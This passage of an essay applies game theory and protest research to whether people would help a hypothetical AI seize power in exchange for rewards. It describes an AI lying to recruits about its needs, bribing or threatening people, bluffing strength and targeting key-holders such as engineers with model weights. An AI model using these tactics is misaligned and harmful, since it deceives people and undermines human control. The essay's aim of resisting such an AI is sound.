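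A potential defector is closer to the shopper, because there are no polls of secret collaborators and nobody outside the AI's operation knows how many helpers it needs. The AI may know how many it has and how many it needs, but it has a reason to misstate both. Hedden allows that an evil demon could plant evidence to convince each person that no tipping point is near, and that each would then be right, given that evidence, to think the act harmless. An AI that tells every candidate "I already have plenty of people" would be doing much the same, so its word should count for little.

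Hedden admits another, more worrying exception. Somebody could arrange for the likely total to be far from the tipping point, as the T-shirt printer does by overproducing. Hedden thinks this improbable in farming, where thousands of producers act independently, but a single AI could do it by recruiting 700 people when it needs 501. Budolfson mentions a similar possibility, in which farmers deliberately waste more animals so that no single purchase matters, and finds it hard to believe that this extra cruelty would make buying the meat acceptable. His example is a good reason not to rest the whole case against defecting on pivotality. A surplus of helpers is less useful as an excuse at the time of the offer, because a candidate can't know that the surplus will exist, and each refusal makes it harder to assemble.

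Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, disagrees with Kagan for another reason. She thinks some acts have no chance of making a difference. In one of Parfit's examples, ten thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply ten thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man one extra drop, too little to affect how he feels. Kagan answers similar cases by imagining a torture machine with a thousand switches. The victim feels nothing before any switch is flipped and is in agony after all of them are, so some switch must make a difference to how the victim feels. Nefsky replies that this is the ancient puzzle of how many grains make a heap, and that philosophers should treat it as an unsolved paradox, not a refutation.

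Nefsky argues that pouring in the water can still have a point, because an act can help by making progress towards an outcome without itself making the difference between one outcome and another. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she argues that other reasons for contributing can't replace this one. Telling people to do their part in a shared project is unconvincing if their part is useless to the project, and if the point is only to express solidarity, they could hold up a banner and keep the water.

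This disagreement affects defection less than it affects thirst or pain. A victim may have to feel a harm for it to count, but a rise of 0.0005 in the AI's chance of winning is real even if nobody notices it. People care whether the AI wins, and a small chance of that can be a large expected harm. In his post *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls treating small chances as no chance the "rounding to zero" fallacy.

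The estimate can be rough. Hedden remarks that buying a chicken can be wrong even if its expected effect is a hundredth of a chicken, provided the suffering is bad enough. In the running example, the first defector can expect a reward of about 3 and does about 50 in harm to the others. The reward would exceed the harm only if buffers and surplus helpers cut the effect of the defection to below about 6 percent of the average.

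### "If I don't, someone else will"

A person can do something important and still make no difference, if someone else would have done it instead. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) treats this as a separate problem, and its main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he opposes, and he knows that another chemist will take the job if he refuses. Kagan's method doesn't help here, because George's taking the job doesn't make the research any more likely to happen. If his replacement is certain and just as capable, the consequences give George no reason to refuse.

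A would-be defector should first ask whether the AI has a limited number of places to fill. In the running example, the AI uses everyone who accepts, so each defector adds to the others and a refusal deprives the AI of the full 0.0005. It may be true there that someone else will defect, but that doesn't excuse defecting. Replacement matters when the AI needs one person for a particular job, such as getting into a particular building.

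If the AI might find a substitute for someone who refuses to help, that person's defection changes its chance of winning by a − q·b, where a is what their help adds, b is what a substitute's help would add, and q is the chance that the AI finds a substitute in time. Suppose five technicians can each open a server hall, the AI needs only one of them, and each would independently accept its offer with probability 0.2. If the first refuses, the chance that at least one of the other four accepts is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, so refusing keeps the AI out about 41 percent of the time. With twenty other technicians, it would do so only about 1 percent of the time.

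Even this overstates how easily the AI can replace people. If only one in five accepts, the AI can expect four refusals for each acceptance, and anyone who refuses may report the offer. The search takes time that the AI may not have, and a substitute may be clumsier or more expensive. Whether someone is replaceable therefore depends on how many people could do this particular job, how many of them would agree, and whether the AI could reach them before the opportunity passed.

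One person's contribution is usually partly replaceable. Venkatesh's example is carbon emissions under a scheme that caps the total and lets firms trade permits. If one household emits a tonne less, other people may buy the spare permits. But some emissions need no permit, so the total still falls, though probably by less than a tonne.

Some people who expect to be replaced also argue that they would do less damage than their replacement. The Life You Can Save's *Making a Difference 101* mentions a version of this argument about banking, in which someone who takes a job that would have been filled anyway might be the nicer banker. In Williams's story, too, the rival chemist would have done the work with more enthusiasm. A gentler collaborator could conceivably protect people. But the argument requires the replacement to be nearly certain as well as worse, and an AI that could easily get a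 more zealous helper has little reason to hire a reluctant one.

### Positions that matter more than the average

The 0.0005 figure is an average, and people are unlikely to be equally useful to an AI. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 people hold the keys, vetoes or rare skills the AI most needs, and that they account for 0.30 of the 0.50 that all the defections add. Each of these ten then raises the AI's chance by 0.03, while each of the other 990 raises it by about 0.0002. When an ordinary person defects, the others lose about 20 in total, and when a key-holder defects, they lose about 3,000. The key-holder also loses 3, so even without any punishment the first key-holder to defect would barely gain from it.

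When the outcome depends on whether a fixed number of people defect, the advantage of an important position can be far greater than its weight suggests. In the threshold example with p = 0.45, an additional official whose defection counts as fifty, perhaps because subordinates follow orders, is pivotal if 451 to 500 of the ordinary people defect. This happens about 49 percent of the time. An ordinary person is pivotal 0.017 percent of the time, so the official has fifty times the weight but is nearly 3,000 times as likely to decide the outcome.

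Rules about who has to agree can change one person's effect as much as rank does. If any one of the five technicians can open the server hall alone, the AI has a 67 percent chance of getting in. If all five have to turn their keys together, the chance is 0.03 percent, and one loyalist can stop it. The only way to replace a person who holds a veto is to remove them from the post or take away the veto.

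The claim "my help makes no difference" is therefore most plausible from the people whose help is least useful to the AI. An engineer with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or an officer who can countermand an order cannot use this excuse just because it works for somebody asked to rent a storage unit.

### Why the AI would pay

Would-be defectors can test the excuse that their help changes nothing by asking why the AI would reward it. Anyone who makes this excuse and still expects a reward has to explain what the AI gains by giving it.

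Some answers are consistent with the excuse. The AI may pay every helper because it doesn't know which ones it needs. It may be buying more help than it needs, or using one person's example to persuade others, although then the defection does change something. The promise may also be empty, since an AI that doesn't intend to pay can make offers to people it doesn't need. Some bribers promise to pay only if the person's help proves decisive, and such offers belong with the other methods of splitting a group. But an AI that pays in advance, or runs a real risk of exposure to make the offer, probably expects something in return.

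A real offer of a reward is good evidence that the help is worth something to the AI, but the size of the reward is weaker evidence of how much the help raises its chance of winning. In the running example, the first defector's reward costs the AI 10 if it wins, or about 3 in expectation, and the defection raises its chance of winning by 0.0005. The bargain is worthwhile for any AI that values victory at more than about 6,000 on the same scale, and control of the world might easily be worth that much to it. The AI could therefore make a real offer for an increase as small as 0.0005, which costs the other 999 people about 50.

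## Deciding which game the choice resembles

Whether a person gains by defecting depends partly on how many others defect. In the running example, the first person to defect should expect to lose by it, and the last should expect to gain. Game theorists study choices like this. Two questions are enough to classify the defector's choice. Would they gain by defecting if everyone else stayed loyal, and would they gain if everyone else defected? A single change to the AI's offer or to the human response can change the answers.

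| Terms | Gain to the first defector | Gain to the last defector | Each person's value if all defect | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 10, no punishment | 2.96 | 7.95 | 28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Reward of 10, punishment of 10 | −4.04 | 5.95 | 26 | Assurance game |
| Prize of 2,000 that the defectors share, punishment of 10 | 593.96 | −0.45 | 19.6 | Chicken |

Under all three sets of terms, each person can expect 70 if nobody defects. The terms differ in what stops people from reaching that outcome, and so in what would help.

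### No punishment: a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and go to prison for longer than if both had kept quiet. The 1,000 people are in the same position if humans never punish defectors. Even the first person to defect gains, and the gain from defecting rises by 0.005 with each further defector.

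Early defectors profit at the others' expense. If 66 or fewer people defect, each defector is better off than if nobody had. Once 67 or more defect, even the defectors are worse off than if everyone had stayed loyal, yet each still has a reason not to go back.

Reassurance does not help here, because a person who knows that the other 999 will stay loyal still gains 2.96 by defecting. The remedy has to change the payoffs or bind people to their promises, though a binding promise would not need to cover everyone. If 161 people were bound to stay loyal while the other 839 defected, each of the 161 could expect 28.05, slightly more than the 28 they would get if everyone defected. But any one of them could get 35.2 by breaking the promise while the other 160 kept it, so an unenforced promise would probably not last.

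### A punishment of 10: an assurance game

In an assurance game, cooperating is better if enough others cooperate, and defecting is better otherwise. It is also called the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone.

With the punishment of 10, the tipping point is the 405th defector, who neither gains nor loses by defecting, when the AI's chance of winning reaches 0.5025. If fewer than 404 others defect, a person does better by staying loyal, and if more than 404 do, a person does better by joining them. Universal loyalty and universal defection are therefore both stable, because nobody wants to be the first to switch.

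So 597 reliably loyal people are enough to protect the whole group. At most 403 others could then defect, and at that number defecting is a losing bet for everybody. Nobody has to force the 597 to keep their word, because each of them prefers loyalty as long as the others stay loyal. But they do need good evidence that the others will.

A much smaller punishment than 10 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because anything above about 4.2 would leave the first defector worse off. A punishment that small would not stop a person from defecting after hundreds of others had, but universal loyalty, once reached, could last.

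### A fixed prize: chicken

Now suppose the AI offers a single prize of 2,000, which the defectors share equally if it wins. The punishment is still 10. A lone defector would get the whole prize if the AI won, for an expected gain of about 594. With 108 defectors, each share is about 18.5 and defecting is still barely worthwhile. A 109th would lose very slightly by joining, and so would anyone after that.

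This is a game of chicken, named after the contest where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each person wants to defect if few others do and to stay loyal if many do. About 108 people defect, and the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.30 to 0.354. Everyone, defector or loyalist, can then expect about 65 instead of 70.

News that most people are loyal doesn't help in this game, because a waverer learns from it that few people will share the prize. Arresting defectors helps less than it seems to, since each arrest leaves a larger share for whoever comes next. Similarly, if one of the 108 had refused, someone else would have had a reason to join, so "if I don't, someone else will" is close to true here. A loyalist can still refuse on moral grounds, but one person's refusal hardly changes the AI's chances.

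Making defection less attractive to everyone would work better. Doubling the punishment would cut the number of defectors from 108 to 47, and so would convincing people that the prize is worth half what the AI claims. Neither would stop everyone from defecting, because the first few defectors have so much to gain.

### Telling the games apart

To tell which game a real offer creates, people would have to know how each person's reward changes as more of them accept. A victorious AI might need few resources to keep every helper safe, so that reward need not shrink, but only one person can be governor of a province. People would also have to know whether defectors expect to suffer if humans win. An offer can combine both kinds of reward, promising safety to everyone who helps and high office to a few.

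People in the same crisis may also be playing different games. Someone who is sure they will never be caught faces a prisoner's dilemma, while a colleague who expects an investigation faces an assurance game. Telling both that everyone else is loyal would give the colleague a good reason to stay loyal but leave the other person's calculation almost unchanged.

### Which outcome an assurance game reaches

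The payoffs of an assurance game do not settle which of its two stable outcomes people will reach. Loyalty is worth 70 to each person if everybody chooses it, but only 20.05 to a person whose 999 companions all defect. Defecting is worth 65.96 to someone who does it alone and 26 to each person if everybody does it, so its best result is lower than loyalty's and its worst result is higher.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to weigh these risks. When two people face the same payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better for a person who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describe it as roughly the best response to a uniform belief, one that treats every possibility as equally likely.

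In a group of 1,000, someone with the uniform belief thinks every possible number of defectors among the other 999 is equally likely. This person can expect about 45.0 from staying loyal and 46.0 from defecting, a gain of 0.96, and so defects, even though universal loyalty would be better for everyone.

The result arises because the tipping point, at 405, is below the halfway mark, which means more than half of the equally likely possibilities favour defecting. A higher punishment raises the tipping point. At a punishment of 12.2, it is about 504, and a person with the uniform belief stays loyal by a narrow margin. The break-even punishment is about 12.1.

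### Why small doubts can lead everyone to defect

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives a reason to take seriously the assumption that every number of defectors is equally likely, though the assumption may seem arbitrary. The paper studies global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error. For games with two players and two choices, it proves that as the errors shrink towards zero, players who reason carefully must both make the risk-dominant choice.

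Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the proof with an example in which two people decide whether to invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, where θ stands for the state of the economy. If θ is above 1, investing is always right, and if θ is below 0, it is always wrong. Between 0 and 1, it is right only if the other person does it too. Each person sees θ with a small error, and the reasoning then runs as follows:

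1. A person whose reading of θ is below 0 stays out.
2. A person whose reading is exactly 0 thinks the other's reading is as likely to be below 0 as above it. There is at least an even chance of investing alone, so the expected payoff is −0.5 at best, and this person stays out too. The same is true of someone whose reading is slightly above 0.
3. Both people can work this out, so the reading below which they stay out is higher than 0. Repeating the argument from the higher reading raises it again.
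4. The same argument works downwards from 1. A person whose reading is 1 has at least an even chance of company and therefore invests, and so does someone whose reading is slightly lower.
5. The two limits meet at 0.5. People invest if their reading is above it and stay out if it is below.

When θ is between 0 and 0.5, both people would gain by investing together, and neither invests.

Morris and Shin show that the answer is the same for a large crowd, and that a simple rule of thumb gives it. Each person estimates θ, supposes that every proportion of the others is equally likely to invest, and picks the better option. The rule works because people can't tell from their own reading whether it is higher or lower than other people's. Someone whose reading is at the cutoff therefore has no reason to think one proportion more likely than another.

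The same reasoning applies to the running example if people are slightly unsure how strong the AI is. If its chance of winning without any helpers were above 0.502, a person would be better off defecting even alone. Below 0.0025, staying loyal would be better even if everybody else defected. Reasoning inwards from these two limits gives a cutoff of about 0.252. An AI with an unaided chance of 0.30 is above the cutoff, so all 1,000 people defect and each has an expected payoff of 26. Increasing the punishment by 2.2, to 12.2, raises the cutoff to about 0.302, so everyone stays loyal and has an expected payoff of 70. Each person can therefore expect 44 more, and nobody is punished because nobody defects.

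Currency attacks are a real example of the same structure. Traders who sell a currency because they expect it to collapse make the collapse more likely. According to the MIT slides, Morris and Shin applied the theory to such attacks in 1998.

Laboratory stag hunts can test whether people reason like this, but the theory also has limits. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends the result to any number of players and choices. A single outcome still survives, but which one may depend on fine details of how people's errors arise. The theory is also of little help with chicken. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, a paper on that kind of game, notes that most of this literature assumes each person has more reason to act when others do.

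Morris and Shin treat the result as a benchmark for what happens when nothing else helps people coordinate. In practice, they write, institutions or repeated dealings will often let people do better. They also consider letting the two investors tell each other what they have seen. If each gains from the other's investment only when both invest, they can tell the truth and reach the best outcome. But if each gains from the other's investment even when staying out, each always wants to encourage the other to invest, and honest talk can break down.

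The running example has the same difficulty. Each additional defector leaves the existing defectors worse off by 0.04, because they also prefer a human victory. Even a person who intends to defect would therefore like everyone else to stay loyal, and has good reason to publicly declare loyalty. So declarations that require no sacrifice are poor evidence of what people will do.

Announcements can still matter if they carry reliable information. Morris and Shin point out that financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers say things traders already know. The reaction is sensible if traders care about one another's behaviour, because each of them learns from a public statement what the others have heard. If a government had good evidence that an AI was weaker than people thought, publishing it would probably prevent more defections than telling the same people one at a time. A public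 demonstration of the AI's strength would have a similarly large effect in encouraging defections.

### How defection could spread from a few people

The players in a global game work out in advance what the others will do. In 1978 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in which people react only to what they see. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

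Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the second person to join, and those two are enough for the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, one person breaks a window and nobody joins in. An observer would probably conclude that the first crowd was violent and the second was peaceful, although 99 of the 100 people in them are the same.

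In the running example everybody has the same payoffs and so the same threshold. Each person needs to see 405 others defect before defecting brings a gain, and nobody starts. But people are likely to differ in how much punishment they expect, because some think they can hide better than others. The following groups are invented, and the thresholds come from the formula for G:

| People | Punishment they expect | Others who must defect first |
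|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0 |
| 330 | 5 | 73 |
| 400 | 10 | 405 |
| 190 | 20 | 736 |

The 80 people who expect a punishment of 4 defect even if no one else does. Once they have, the next 330 defect, bringing the total to 410. That is enough for the 400 who expect a punishment of 10, and once 810 have defected, the remaining 190 do too. All 1,000 have then defected, and the AI's chance of winning is 0.80.

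Suppose instead that ten of the original 80 learn that the authorities are better at catching defectors than they had thought, and now expect a punishment of 5. Only 70 people defect at first, three short of the number needed to bring in anyone else, and the AI's chance stops at 0.335. The average punishment people expect has risen by only 0.01. The outcome depends on whether enough people defect at each stage to set off the next, and the average is almost no guide to that.

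Cascades also weaken the excuse that one person's help makes no difference, because a single defection might set off several hundred more. In a crowd of 1,000 whose thresholds run from 0 to 999, nobody defects if the person with the lowest threshold stays loyal.

A cascade can happen only if people see or hear about the defections, so the model fits public acts, such as a general announcing that his troops will no longer fight, better than it fits secret help to an AI. A public act could also cause tipping by persuading people that the AI is winning. The model cannot predict when a cascade will start, because exact thresholds would be impossible to measure. But it suggests that an early effort to deter the people readiest to defect could be worth far more than a later effort to deter everyone else.

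### Evidence from protests in Hong Kong

Economists describe people's actions as strategic complements if each person has more reason to act when others act, and as strategic substitutes if each has less. Loyalty is a complement in the assurance game and a substitute in chicken. Nobody has run an experiment on resistance to an AI, but researchers have tested how people who might join a political protest respond to news about how many others will come.

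Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants they thought were planning to. The day before, they told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17 percent. Two weeks after the march, they asked everyone whether they had gone. The three surveys were completed by 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong.

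Hearing the true figure changed students' expectations in different directions, depending on what they had guessed:

| Students' earlier guess | Change in expected turnout after hearing the figure | Marched, among those told | Marched, among those not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17 percent | Up about 4.5 points | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Above 17 percent | Down about 9.5 points | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

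Students were less likely to march when they learned that more of their fellow students planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's chance of marching by about half a point. The march was smaller than almost anyone had expected, so the finding rests on only 37 students who attended, and the drop in attendance among those who had guessed too low is only weakly significant. Attendance was also self-reported, but people tend to say they do things they hear are popular, and that bias would have worked against this result.

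Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Students may feel less needed once they think a march will have enough people to succeed. They also thought the government was more likely to crack down violently on a larger march. And going to a small march is a better way to show one's friends one's commitment.

They do not claim that every protest works like this. The July marches are part of a long-running movement, and in 2016 Hong Kong still tolerated them. Cantoni and colleagues expect others' participation to give people more reason to join a single uprising that will either overthrow a government or end in defeat. They expect the same where the authorities will punish any protest, since a larger crowd then offers some protection. An attempted AI takeover that people had one chance to stop would be closer to such an uprising than to an annual march.

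### Evidence from protests in Germany

An experiment in Germany found both complements and substitutes at the same events. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, held protests in Berlin in May 2018 and in Erfurt in May 2019, and left-leaning groups organised a counterprotest each time. Researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 people who might attend on one side or the other. They gave each person an expert forecast of the turnout on both sides, randomly choosing a low or a high one. The forecasts were 5,000 or 10,000 in Berlin and 1,000 or 3,000 in Erfurt.

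Right-wing respondents who saw the high forecast for their own side were 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would probably or certainly go, a fall of about 15 percent. Left-wing respondents who saw the high forecast for their side were 5.8 points more likely to say so, a rise of about 23 percent. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group. These figures measure stated intentions. To measure attendance, the researchers asked respondents to send photographs of themselves at the protest, but few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. The Berlin photographs show the same pattern as the intentions, but the result is statistically significant only for the left.

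The researchers' best explanation for the difference is social. The left-wing respondents knew more people who had protested before and were more likely to describe protests as fun. They could also expect more public approval. In a national survey, 43 percent said they would praise the Berlin counterprotesters and 24 percent said they would scorn them, compared with 20 percent and 54 percent for the AfD's protesters. A larger crowd may have made the left's protest more enjoyable and more widely admired, enough to outweigh the temptation to leave it to others. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is more tentative than the main result.

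Neither experiment closely matches the choice to defect. Marching takes time and may be dangerous, whereas a loyalist in the running example only has to turn down an offer. The protesters also could not expect a reward from the other side. The finding that people ignored the size of the opposing crowd is therefore weak evidence that they would ignore an AI's growing strength, which would directly affect their expected gain from joining it.

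The protests are more like active resistance, such as guarding a server hall or investigating suspected collaborators. People might reasonably leave such work to others while still refusing to help the AI, so the same population could face an assurance game over defecting and something closer to chicken over volunteering. News that thousands of people had refused to help the AI would then encourage others to refuse, but news that thousands had volunteered as guards might discourage others from volunteering and leave the next server hall short of guards. The German results suggest that this discouraging effect is weaker, and can even reverse, among people who know one another and expect approval for taking part.

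## Pricing rewards and punishments that depend on who wins

How much a promised reward or punishment is worth to a person today depends on who that person thinks will win. In the running example, a punishment of 10 keeps people loyal as long as they expect most others to stay loyal. The same punishment means almost nothing to someone who is sure that the AI will win, because only a victorious human government could carry it out. Likewise, the AI's reward means almost nothing to someone who is sure that the AI will lose, because a defeated AI could not deliver it.

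### Tullock's paradox of revolution

The American economist Gordon Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, analysed a similar choice, that of a person deciding whether to join a revolt. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, give a simplified version of his model. Someone who suffers under a regime would gain V from its overthrow. Joining the revolt has an expected cost C, because the rebel might suffer injury or punishment. There are three possible situations:

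| Strength of the revolt | Join | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Wins without this person | V − C | V |
| Evenly matched, so this person decides it | V − C | 0 |
| Loses even with this person | −C | 0 |

Joining brings a benefit only in the middle row. If p is the probability of that row, joining is worth p·V − C more than staying at home. In a large revolt p is tiny, so V hardly affects the decision, however much the person hates the regime. By this reasoning, each person should leave the fighting to others, yet vast numbers of people have taken part in revolutions.

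Tullock argued that people decide whether to join a revolution based on private rewards and penalties. A rebel may hope for money or office from the new government and fear punishment from the old one. Tullock also included the "entertainment value" of taking part, since people accept small risks for fun. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) explains that he expected threats to a dictator to come almost entirely from high officials, who have enough influence to affect the outcome and can hope for posts afterwards. On this view, a population's suffering is a poor guide to whether its government will fall.

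In the running example, the shared benefit of a human victory counts for only 0.05 in one person's decision, compared with a reward and a punishment of 10 each. Tullock's reasoning suggests that an AI would recruit more people by offering private gains than by arguing that its rule would be good for everyone.

An AI might also avoid a problem that rebels face. Courtois and colleagues discuss the objection, made by the philosopher Jon Elster among others, that a group cannot hand out rewards until somebody organises it, and the first organisers bear the costs and risks. A single AI with its own money could pay people without first persuading anyone to organise.

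### How large a punishment has to be

Rearranging the formula for G from the section on the wager gives the punishment that makes defecting a losing bet:

F ≥ (P·r − d·H) / (1 − P)

The top line is the defector's expected reward minus the cost of making a human victory less likely. The bottom line is the chance that humans win and can punish anyone. With a reward of 10, the punishment has to be at least this large:

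| AI's chance of winning (P) | Expected reward | Chance that humans can punish | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.70 | about 4 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | about 10 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.20 | about 40 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 189 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.01 | 985 |

From the first row to the last, the expected reward a little more than triples, but the required punishment grows more than 200-fold, so threats of later punishment fail when humans most need them.

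In the running example, the AI's chance of winning never rises above 0.80, so a punishment of 40 would deter everyone, whatever they expected the others to do. The last two rows apply if the AI grows stronger for some other reason, such as an army surrendering.

No court could threaten a punishment of 985, because a punishment of 100 would take away everything that a human victory is worth to a person. If 100 is the limit, the threat no longer deters defection once the AI's chance of winning passes about 0.91. Defectors may also expect to escape punishment. Tuncer (2010), in *Incentives to Revolt*, follows the sociologist James Coleman in multiplying the loss by the probability of punishment. If the authorities would identify only one defector in four, even the maximum punishment amounts to an expected loss of 25, which stops deterring defection at a chance of about 0.72.

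A promise to reward loyalists after a human victory has the same weakness, and it is more expensive. If everyone stays loyal, a government that threatened punishment has no one to punish, but one that promised bonuses owes them to 1,000 people. The AI can exploit the same difference by threatening loyalists instead of rewarding helpers. A threat to make loyalists worse off by 10 if the AI wins affects people's choice almost as much as a reward of 10 for helpers, and the more people the threat persuades, the fewer the AI would have to punish.

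Appearances therefore matter a great deal. Tuncer describes "power theories" of revolution, in which rebels try to look strong more than they try to win sympathy, because people want to be on the winning side. Suppose a rumour raises people's estimate of the AI's chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.55. Though the AI has offered nothing new, the expected reward rises by 1 and the expected punishment falls by 1, so the gain from defecting goes from −1.05 to 0.95.

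Heavier punishment helps but does not solve this problem. With a punishment of 40, defecting is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of winning is above about 0.80. But a rise of ten percentage points in that chance now adds 5 to the gain from defecting instead of 2. A government that relies on severe threats therefore has more to lose from a bluff that takes people's estimates past 0.80.

Apolte's model of revolt has a tipping point like the one in the assurance game, because a government with many disloyal subjects is less likely to survive and punish them. Past that point, the government could stop disloyalty from spreading by increasing the penalty, but Apolte notes that expectations sometimes change so quickly that it cannot enforce the penalty needed. The government may also choose not to raise the penalty for ethical reasons.

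### Payoffs that do not wait for the outcome

The AI could pay its helpers in advance. The first defector loses 4.04 by accepting a promise of 10 but gains 2.96 by accepting 10 now, because money paid now is worth the same whoever wins. Whatever the odds, deterring someone paid in advance takes a punishment exactly 10 larger than deterring someone promised the same amount. The punishment needed rises from about 4 to 14 when the AI's chance of winning is 0.30, and from 985 to 995 when it is 0.99, so paying in advance is most useful to an AI that will probably lose.

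It also removes the need for trust. The calculations so far depend on a victorious AI keeping its promises, and we don't know whether it would. Human revolutions are a discouraging precedent. Kuran (1989) observes that revolutionary governments go on to repress people who risked their lives for the revolution.

Immediate benefits seem to have mattered to Vietnamese peasants under French rule, a case Courtois and colleagues take from the political scientist Samuel Popkin. Religious organisations and the communist-led Viet Minh represented peasants in disputes with landlords, helped them deal with officials and got their rents reduced, but only if the peasants joined. Popkin argued that revolt depended more on organisation than on misery. A famine around 1900 killed 30,000 people in two central provinces without causing widespread protest. The same area revolted in 1930 after a less severe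 famine, and by then more than 300 Communists were active there.

Humans can weaken the effect of rewards given in advance by confiscating them after a human victory, which makes the rewards depend on who wins again. Confiscation is harder if the defector has already spent the money, and impossible if the reward was a cure for an illness.

Humans can also penalize defectors before the outcome is known. Besides punishment after a failed revolt, Tuncer lists the sanctions that the authorities impose during the conflict and the friendships and activities that a participant gives up. At even odds, an expected immediate loss of 4.95 would deter a defector without any later punishment. If the AI had a 0.99 chance of winning, the expected loss would have to be 9.85. It never has to exceed the reward of 10, so a one in four chance of an immediate loss of 40 would deter people whatever the odds. When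 an AI is close to winning, better investigation therefore deters more than longer sentences, which apply only if the AI loses.

Arresting a defector also stops them from helping the AI, but it may be a smaller punishment than it appears. A defector who expects the AI to win also expects it to release them, so only the time served before then is an immediate punishment. If they expect the struggle to be over in a week, a twenty-year sentence seems hardly worse to them than a seven-day one.

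Social exclusion works better against public defection than secret defection, because it depends on other people knowing what the defector has done. It can backfire if neighbours shun an innocent person on suspicion, because that person then has less to lose by accepting an offer. A defector whose friends have all joined the AI may win their approval.

Conscience can deter people from defecting even when nobody would investigate them. The economist Morris Silver widened Tullock's entertainment value into "psychic income", which includes a sense of duty to one's country or to humanity as well as a taste for conspiracy and violence. In the running example, the first defector harms the other 999 people by a total of about 17 times what the defector gains. So even someone who cares about each of them only 6 percent as much as about themselves would not defect first, with no punishment in place.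 The excuse that one person's help makes no difference is dangerous partly because it weakens this restraint.

Olson advised readers not to dwell on moral motives because they are hard to measure, and a theorist could use them to explain almost any choice after the event. But leaving them out can also mislead. Courtois and colleagues point out that Lenin told young workers in Zurich in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. He was in power before the end of the year. A politician's claim to be selfless is weak evidence, but if Lenin really doubted he would live to see the victory, he was not counting on a reward from it.

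### Severity and amnesty

A harsh penalty gives people a reason not to defect. Once they have defected, it also gives them a reason not to come back.

Suppose a defector has second thoughts when the AI's chance of winning is 0.35. Staying with the AI brings an expected reward of 3.5. If humans would impose the full punishment of 10 on a defector who returns, the only benefit of returning is a slightly better chance of a human victory, which is worth about 0.045. So the defector stays, even though the AI will probably lose. If humans offered a full pardon, returning would be better than staying by 3.05.

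Very severe punishments are worse still. If the punishment is above 90, a defector would be better off under the AI, with the reward, than under humans, and so would want the AI to win. Deterring a new defector when the AI's chance of winning is 0.95 takes a punishment of 189, which would give everyone who had already defected a reason to keep fighting for the AI.

Pardons can also encourage defection. Someone who expects to be able to claim a pardon at any time can defect, wait, and return if the AI starts to lose. A general amnesty after the war can have a similar effect if people expect it. If they think there is a 50% chance of one, the expected punishment falls from 10 to 5, and defecting becomes worthwhile starting with the 74th defector instead of the 405th.

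The difference between the punishment for staying with the AI and the punishment for returning draws defectors back. A government could therefore threaten a heavy penalty and pardon those who return before a deadline. The deadline should come while the outcome is still in doubt, and the government could ask for something useful in exchange for the pardon, such as evidence or the return of stolen access. The offer works only if defectors believe the government will honour it and can protect them from the AI.

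### The Treason Act of 1495

An English law still in force dealt with the same problem for loyalists. After Henry VII defeated Richard III at Bosworth in August 1485, he dated his reign from the day before the battle. This made traitors of men who had fought for Richard while he was still king. If a rival could do this after winning, soldiers had a reason to abandon any king who seemed likely to lose.

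*The Act 11 Hen. 7 1495* protected anyone who gave faithful service in war to the king "for the time being" from losing life, land or goods for it. In effect, Parliament tried to stop people from being punished for loyalty to a king who later lost. A proviso denied this protection to anyone who later abandoned their allegiance, so people could not use it as cover for changing sides.

The protection was weak because it depended on the winner's respect for the law. Parliament declared any later measure to the contrary void, but it could not enforce this against a conqueror. Courts could also read the Act narrowly. Sir Henry Vane, who had served the republic that replaced Charles I, relied on it at his treason trial in 1662. The court held that it covered only service to a king, and Vane was beheaded.

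An AI that had taken power would have no reason to obey such a law, so a modern version could not protect loyalists from it. But a government could still use the law's distinction between serving whoever holds power and helping a challenger seize it. If an AI took control of a region, people would still have to run its hospitals and water supply. The government could promise in advance not to punish this ordinary work, so that these people would not need the AI to survive in order to escape punishment.

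### The French purge after 1944

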